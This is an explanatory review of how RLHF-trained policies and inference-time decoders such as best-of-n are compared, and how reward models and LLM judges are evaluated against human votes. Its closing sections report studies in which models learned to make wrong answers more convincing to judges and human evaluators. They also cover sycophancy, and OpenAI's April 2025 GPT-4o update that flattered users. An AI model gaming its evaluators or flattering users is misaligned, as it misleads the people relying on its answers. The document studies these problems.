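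For the chatbot test, Mudgal and colleagues started every method from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google language model. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then used it to train the prefix scorers and the policies. They trained the policies with PPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO with a different penalty against extreme solutions. DPO and IPO learned from pairs of newly generated answers scored by the reward model, which made the comparison with PPO fairer. The prompts came from Reddit conversations rather than from HH-RLHF.

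PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, compared each method's answers with the untreated model's. It was instructed to pick the answer that was more "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". The instructions didn't mention harm, so a high win rate is mainly evidence of helpfulness and good manners.

The researchers varied the strength of every method and plotted win rate against KL divergence up to 10. At equal divergence, best-of-K won most often. Blockwise decoding came next and did far better than PPO and IPO. Tokenwise decoding was little better than the trained policies.

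Blockwise decoding probably didn't match best-of-K because its prefix scorer is less accurate than the reward model that best-of-K uses. On 1,500 pairs of finished answers from the HH-RLHF test set, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the CD-Q prefix scorer.

### Equal divergence and equal cost

Mudgal and colleagues compared methods at equal KL divergence because they used divergence as a rough measure of how much a method might damage the model's other abilities or exploit the reward model. But best-of-n achieves close to the highest win rate possible for a given divergence, so this comparison favors it. Users see the answer, the delay and perhaps the price, but not the divergence.

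Matching on divergence can also let a decoding method use far more computation than a trained policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tested best-of-n up to a divergence of 5, which took 405 drafts per prompt, while a trained policy with the same divergence generates only one.

Whether a training method beats a decoding method can depend on what the experimenter holds equal between them. In an invented example, training produces a policy that draws evenly from the top 60% of the answers an untreated model could write to a prompt, ranked by reward score. One answer from this policy beats one from the untreated model 70% of the time, and the policy's KL divergence from the untreated model is log(1 / 0.6), or 0.51. The decoding method is best-of-n sampling from the untreated model, which beats a single untreated answer with probability n /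 (n + 1). The table gives each method's win rate against a single untreated answer.

| Held equal | Trained policy | Untreated model with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| One draft each | 70% (KL 0.51) | 50% (KL 0) |
| KL divergence of about 0.5 | 70% (one draft) | 75% (three drafts, KL 0.43) |
| Three drafts each | 85% (KL 0.94) | 75% (KL 0.43) |

The trained policy wins at equal computation but loses at roughly equal divergence. In the bottom row, the trained policy also uses best-of-3, which is the fair comparison for a developer who can generate three drafts per answer. Training also takes resources, but only once, while extra drafts take more computation for every answer.

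With length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues compared blockwise decoding of the model without DPO training with best-of-K from a DPO policy, using the same K of 4, 8 or 16. Blockwise decoding gave the better tradeoff between length and KL divergence. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they applied both blockwise decoding and best-of-K to a DPO policy with K = 4, and the two performed about equally well.

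Combining training with decoding also reduced computation. At a KL divergence of about 5, blockwise decoding of the untreated model used K = 32. Blockwise decoding of a DPO policy, whose training accounted for half of that divergence, needed only K = 8 for a similar or slightly better win rate, even though the prefix scorer had not been trained on that policy's answers.

Sriraman and Block prove that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal, but their proof covers only methods that draw complete answers and then choose among them. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for decoders that adapt their sampling during generation, as blockwise decoding does.

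### Training a policy for its decoder

The policy that gives the best single answers may not be the right one to train if a developer plans to use best-of-4. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains for the inference-time win rate, which is how often the trained policy's final answer beats the starting model's when both use the same decoder.

In another invented example, policy A is the one above, which draws evenly from the best 60% of the starting model's answers. Policy B draws 38% of its answers from the best 5% and the rest evenly from the other 95%. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.51 from the starting model.

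| Decoder used by both sides | Policy A's win rate | Policy B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 70% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-4 | 64% | 85% |

Policy A never writes very bad answers, but best-of-4 would usually discard them anyway. Policy B writes many mediocre answers, but 85% of the time at least one of its four drafts is in the top 5%. A developer who tested only single answers would choose A, even though B would make a better chatbot with best-of-4.

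InfAlign's training method first replaces each reward score with a calibrated reward, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. A tie counts as half. In the wine-stain example, "detergent" scores higher than 85% of answers and ties with the 15% that also recommend it, so its calibrated reward is 0.925. "Salt" gets 0.60 and "bleach" gets 0.015.

These values don't depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero point or scale, but they are wrong if the reward model misranks the answers. Balashankar and colleagues estimated them by drawing 100 answers per prompt from the starting model, which took about 29% of total training time.

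They then transform the calibrated reward u to suit the decoder and train the policy with PPO. For best-of-4 they use exp(10u), which gives an answer at the top of the range about 150 times the reward of a median one. Training therefore rewards occasional excellent answers much more than improvements to poor ones.

For safety, they consider the opposite case, worst-of-n, in which an attacker asks the same harmful question n times and keeps the most harmful answer. Here they use −exp(−10u), which penalizes the lowest-ranked answers most. In the example above, a policy like A would be better.

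The paper proves that, for any decoder, ordinary KL-penalized training produces the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that transformation. For best-of-n and worst-of-n, the right transformation doesn't depend on the language model or the reward model, so the researchers could search for one with simple simulations.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

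Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2-S, training separate reward models on 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. They compared it with ordinary PPO, IPO and two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n, at a range of KL divergences:

| Test | Reward used for InfAlign | Gain over the best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, best-of-4 | exp(10u) | up to 3% |
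| Harmlessness, worst-of-4 | −exp(−10u) | up to 5% |
| Either, one draft | u, with no transformation | somewhat higher win rate, no figure given |

The gain on helpfulness was larger with best-of-32 than with best-of-4. A milder transformation, exp(5u), worked better for best-of-2, as the simulations had predicted. That agreement supports the explanation that the gain comes from matching training to the decoder.

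"Up to" refers to the largest gap along a curve, not the average gap. The judge was also a reward model, built on the larger PaLM 2-M, and it matched the human labels on 77.7% of helpfulness pairs and 77.0% of harmlessness pairs. It was trained on the same crowdworker datasets as the reward models used for training, so it may share some of their errors. A 3% gain by this measure could be smaller or larger if people judged the responses.

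### What the three experiments held equal

| | DPO dialogue test | Controlled decoding | InfAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same | Same |
| Source of the reward | Same comparisons, with a reward model only for best-of-128 | Same reward model, but a less accurate scorer for prefixes | Same comparisons, with and without calibration |
| Decoding settings | Each method's best temperature | Different by design | Same decoder for both sides |
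| KL divergence | Not matched | Matched | Matched |
| Drafts per answer | 1 against 128 | Matched in some tests | Matched |
| Answer length | Not controlled | Controlled in one test | Not controlled |

No experiment can match a trained policy and best-of-n on everything. If they use the same number of drafts, their KL divergences will usually differ. The experimenter has to decide which quantity matters and report the others.

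It is hard to choose one temperature for comparing methods because the same setting can help one and hurt another. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO's summaries improved at lower temperatures while PPO's got worse, probably because PPO had sampled at temperature 1 during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that PPO did best at temperature 0, so no single temperature seems to suit PPO in general.

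*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses greedy decoding for every model so that differences come from the policies and not from sampling noise. However, this would penalize a policy that works best at a higher temperature. Tuning each method's temperature on separate prompts avoids that problem.

Answer length needs to be checked for both trained policies and decoding methods. When Mudgal and colleagues steered answers toward higher helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the answers got longer. Adding a length penalty brought them back to normal length but lowered the win rate, so some of the original gain had depended on the extra words. They could add the penalty during decoding, whereas a trained policy would have needed retraining.

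Correcting for length can also change the ranking of trained policies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) reports that its own method ranked first on AlpacaEval 2.0 with or without the correction. DPO ranked second by ordinary win rate, at 24.60%, but SimPO, another method that trains on pairs of answers, ranked second by length-controlled win rate, at 25.91%.

### Newer decoders and the lack of human judges

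*GenARM* (2024) has one of the more closely matched comparisons on HH-RLHF. It trains a reward model that scores each next token directly, to guide a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. The DPO baseline starts from the same language model and trains for one pass through the same data. GPT-4 slightly preferred GenARM's answers to DPO's, while the older decoders ARGS and CARDS did worse than GenARM. But GenARM runs a 7-billion-parameter reward model beside the language model for every answer and DPO doesn't, so DPO gets nearly the same quality with less compute per answer.

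Using a smaller model to guide decoding would reduce the extra computation for each answer. In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a small "doctor" model on human preferences and use it to steer a large "patient" model whose weights stay fixed. They report that this beats DPO. The doctor still needs training, so a fair comparison would count both that training and the extra computation for each answer.

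Some decoders take their reward from a trained policy. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which compares a model's token probabilities before and after preference training and uses the difference to guide a third model that has not had preference training. This can work because, under DPO's formula, the log ratio between the first two models is itself a reward. The decoder's results therefore depend partly on the training method that produced the ratio.

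The recent evidence from human raters covers training methods but not decoding methods. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had non-expert annotators compare a policy trained by reinforcement learning with its starting model. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the starting model on 8.7%, leaving about 41% as ties. The majority vote of four LLM judges gave the trained policy 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. Both groups favored the trained policy overall, but ties were nearly twice as common among the human annotators.

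That would matter more when comparing a good trained policy with a good decoder, since their answers are likely to be closer in quality. GPT-4 slightly preferred GenARM to DPO. People might also slightly prefer GenARM, or they might judge many of the pairs to be ties. They might even prefer DPO, as they did in the summary test, where GPT-4 missed that preference when given the simple prompt.

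## Nine reward models tested by 12,190 human votes

To find out whether a reward model is good enough, a developer normally has to train a chatbot with it and ask people what they think of the chatbot. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, then looked for cheaper measurements that would have predicted which chatbots people liked.

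The best predictor was accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Its correlation with the human ratings was about 0.77, but nine reward models are too few to show how strong the link is. Later work found that accuracy alone isn't enough. Human votes are also limited, because people sometimes prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

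### Nine chatbots from one language model

Every chatbot started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Frick and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Chatbot Arena users and 1,000 from tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at varying temperatures, 128,000 in all.

Each reward model then scored all the answers. For every prompt, the researchers took the reward model's highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer from a random place in its ranking as the rejected one. They used the same random places for all nine reward models. They then trained one copy of the language model on each set of 8,000 pairs with DPO, so the nine chatbots differed only in which reward model had ranked the answers.

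For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena visitors compared these chatbots, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two other Llama models. An estimated 6,120 people cast the 12,190 votes. At least half of those people voted only once, so correlated votes from the same person are less of a problem. The nine chatbots and the unmodified model all ran at temperature 0.2, so the differences between them can't be due to decoding settings.

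The table compares the results with each reward model's accuracy and rank correlation, both measured on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes on answers by 20 well-known chatbots. Accuracy leaves out ties. The rank correlation shows how closely the reward model's ranking of those 20 chatbots matches the human ranking, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena Score of the trained chatbot (95% interval) |
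|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untouched model) | | | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
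| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Arena Scores use the Elo scale, so the top chatbot's 38-point lead over the untouched model corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Even the best and worst of the nine are only 44 points apart, which corresponds to a 56% win rate for the best.

Four of the nine chatbots scored slightly below the untouched model in the human votes. The differences are well within chance error, so training probably didn't noticeably change how much people liked these chatbots. Training a chatbot toward answers that a reward model scores highly normally raises its reward-model score, so a developer who looked only at that score could easily have counted these four as successes.

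Longer answers and heavier formatting explain only a small part of the gains. When Frick and colleagues corrected the scores for length and formatting, the top chatbot's lead over the untouched model fell from 38 points to 32.

### What predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues tested 12 metrics. Some used the 16,038 votes, and others used 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as math and programming problems, to see whether a reward model could pick out the correct answers from 32 attempts by the same chatbot.

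Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Scores best. The paper's main correlation is 0.77, but the overall accuracies in the table give about 0.71. The ability to recognize correct answers was also a useful predictor, and mathematics was the most predictive single subject.

Scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. That may be weak evidence about RewardBench in general, because the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it. Similarly, height is a poor guide to skill among professional basketball players, who were selected partly for being tall.

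A reward model's rank correlation with human preference barely predicted whether training with it would improve a chatbot. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B best matched the human ranking of the 20 chatbots, but it had the lowest accuracy, and training with it brought no gain. OffsetBias-8B matched the ranking worst, but people clearly preferred the chatbot trained with it to the original model.

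A reward model can rank chatbots well even if it ranks individual answers badly, because its random errors, like those of human labelers, cancel out over many comparisons. In training, however, it labels each pair only once, so every error becomes a wrong label.

The group's shorter account, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

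Accuracy can also be misleading. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently favors the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of the human votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models matched. When people had preferred the shorter answer, it was right only 6% of the time. OffsetBias-8B was slightly less accurate overall but was right on 54% of those votes.

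### How much nine reward models can show

To put a confidence interval around a correlation r, statisticians usually convert it to

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and its 95% interval is 1.02 ± 0.80. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95. More votes would make each Arena Score more precise, but only more reward models would narrow this interval much.

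The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracies and were used to train the most popular chatbots. Without them, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena Score falls from 0.71 to about 0.28. Because they belong to the same family, they are weaker evidence than two unrelated reward models would be. Several of the researchers had helped develop Athene, but this couldn't have swayed the voters, who didn't know which chatbot was which.

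Another concern is that the paper's main charts cover 74 combinations of metric and category, so the strongest correlation could be due to chance. With nine reward models, a single useless metric would reach a correlation of 0.77 about 0.8% of the time, but the best of 74 independent useless metrics would do so about 43% of the time. The real chance is lower because the metrics overlap, and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start. The finding is plausible, but someone should repeat it with new reward models.

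Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average did. With accuracy as the measure, the correlation reached 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. That makes sense, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from one of 0.77.

The researchers note that they tested only one base model and one training method, and that PPO may need a reward model with different properties.

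### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

The DPO training in this experiment used only the order of each reward model's scores, while PPO also uses their size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of the scores can make a less accurate reward model more useful for training.

Their explanation depends on reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ across the answers a policy is likely to write. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy gets little information about what to change.

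The wine-stain example shows the effect if we add a sixth answer, gasoline, which is the worst and which the policy almost never gives. Reward model A ranks every answer correctly, but most of its scores are close together. Reward model B identifies only the best answer.

| Answer, best to worst | Probability | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent | 15% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Salt | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
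| Water | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Vinegar | 7% | −0.01 | 0 |
| Bleach | 3% | −0.02 | 0 |
| Gasoline | almost 0 | −1 | 0 |

A orders all 15 pairs correctly, while B correctly orders only the five that include detergent. A is ideal for best-of-n because it always picks the best draft. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the first update changes an answer's raw score in the policy in proportion to

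probability × (reward score − mean reward score)

For detergent, this is 0.15 × (0.02 − 0.0067) = 0.002 with A and 0.15 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.1275 with B. The policy therefore starts moving toward detergent about 64 times as fast with B, even though B gives salt and bleach the same score.

Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the minimum time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

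They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B with a method related to PPO. They used ArmoRM in place of human judgment and trained five other reward models on its choices. They made a seventh by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. This seventh model was perfectly accurate by definition but improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM.

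That advantage didn't last. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still helps protect against overoptimization, especially in long runs.

In another test, the researchers used four public reward models with several starting policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also changed with the starting policy, so no single benchmark ranking can identify the right one for every chatbot.

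These experiments had no human judges. ArmoRM defined the true reward, and it matched only 60.6% of the Arena votes in Frick and colleagues' data. The results are good evidence about how training responds to a reward model, but they don't show what people would think of the chatbots.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training differently.

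### Picking the best answer to one prompt

Best-of-n only requires ranking answers to the same prompt correctly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed how a common way of checking a judge can miss errors in this ranking.

Researchers often check a judge by measuring the correlation between its scores and reference scores across many prompts and answers. Suppose three answers to a laundry question have true qualities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and three answers to a tax question have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A judge that gives every laundry answer 0.8 and every tax answer 0.3 has a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, but it can't tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

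The opposite error is also possible. A reward model's scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, which can lower the overall correlation without changing how the model ranks responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each answered four times by similar Llama chatbots. GPT-5 rated each answer individually on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores came from differences between prompts.

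The practical measure is recovery, which is how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the judge achieves. For example, if random picks average 0.70 in quality and the best answers average 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Many of the failures were ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg showed it two answers and asked which was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflated both recovery figures. Direct comparison didn't help in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the extra computation.

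Other judges varied widely on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five. GPT-5.2's result shows that a judge can do well on both measures, though the reference scores came with an existing dataset and may not reflect true quality.

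The choice of answers also affects the results. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. A developer who uses best-of-n usually has to choose among similar answers, because they all come from the same chatbot. In a test of that situation, recovery was only 2.2%. The test's 24 prompts are too few to give a reliable figure, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on the kind of choice it will have to make.

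### How often recent reward models agree with people

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind CARDS, give more recent accuracy figures in *DualEval*. They compared a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with a proprietary one that the company behind Chatbot Arena trained on more than five million human comparisons. The table shows how often each model picked the answer people preferred, excluding ties.

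| Type of prompt | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Math | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert knowledge | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday requests | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Each row covers 120 to 376 pairs, so the percentages are uncertain by roughly 5 to 8 points. The proprietary model clearly leads on everyday requests, but its lead on expert knowledge could be due to chance. Its advantage probably comes partly from training on the same kind of votes it had to predict.

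The choice of reward model strongly affected which chatbots looked best. The researchers ranked 18 chatbots on everyday requests using scores from each of two reward models, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.25. Someone comparing two of these chatbots by average reward score could easily have reached opposite conclusions depending on the reward model. In the other three areas, the researchers combined the reward scores with results from tests that have correct answers, and the correlation rose to between 0.84 and 0.99.

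### When approval rises without correctness

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the human choice, which Frick and colleagues acknowledge isn't always the correct answer. When they corrected the Arena Scores for length and formatting, accuracy on human votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while skill at recognizing correct answers predicted them as well as before. This suggests that style influenced the votes.

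The more serious worry is that training on human approval teaches a chatbot to win approval for wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which Zhou (2026) cites in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* as showing that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators.

Zhou looked for the same problem with an LLM judge. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its verdicts with DPO. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

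The wrong answers had become more convincing. The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before this training and 89% afterward, and judges from other model families also accepted more of them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval didn't become inflated.

Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. When the model could reason step by step, it was right far more often, and the gap between approval and correctness was only about 9 to 13 points. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before assessing the answer cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Human raters might benefit from the same procedure, but Zhou didn't test people.

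People can also favor answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues analyzed HH-RLHF and found that crowdworkers were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its users sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in human labels and proves that it predicts when a reward model will favor agreement over correctness.

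*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. On questions that contained a misconception, the highly sycophantic chatbot was rated more validating 90% of the time but more accurate only 23% of the time. On open questions, the two chatbots' accuracy ratings didn't differ significantly. A comparison that mostly used open questions might therefore not reveal the difference in accuracy, and voters who share a misconception may not notice the error.

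### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. On April 25, 2025, it released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy.

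Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI released the model anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a product. Offline evaluations hadn't caught the problem either.

A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because the users may really have preferred the new answers when they rated them. The test didn't measure how people would feel about the chatbot after using it for longer, or whether its encouragement was good for them.

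### Why human choice still matters

Despite these problems, human choice is still the most direct evidence of what users want, and a reward model that matches 60% of people's choices is a poor substitute for it. The predictions of reward models and LLM judges still contain the human errors that these models learned from, along with new ones.

Tests with correct answers avoid some of these errors but cover only some of what people ask. They can check a sum or a computer program, but not whether someone likes the tone of a wedding speech. Li and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in *DualEval* and say that Arena votes better reflect open-ended use.

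Users also helped expose the GPT-4o problem by complaining about the flattery within days, even though others had rated the new model well in tests. These complaints were human judgments too, but unlike a thumbs-up, which records only a first reaction to one answer, they came from people who had used the chatbot in their own conversations and could object to anything they disliked.

When people vote can matter even for a simple question. Someone who asks how to remove a wine stain will usually vote before washing the shirt. That vote is good evidence of which answer looked more helpful, but a second vote after the wash would be better evidence of which answer actually helped more. For questions with known answers, an experimenter can immediately report how often the preferred answer was correct, alongside the win rate.
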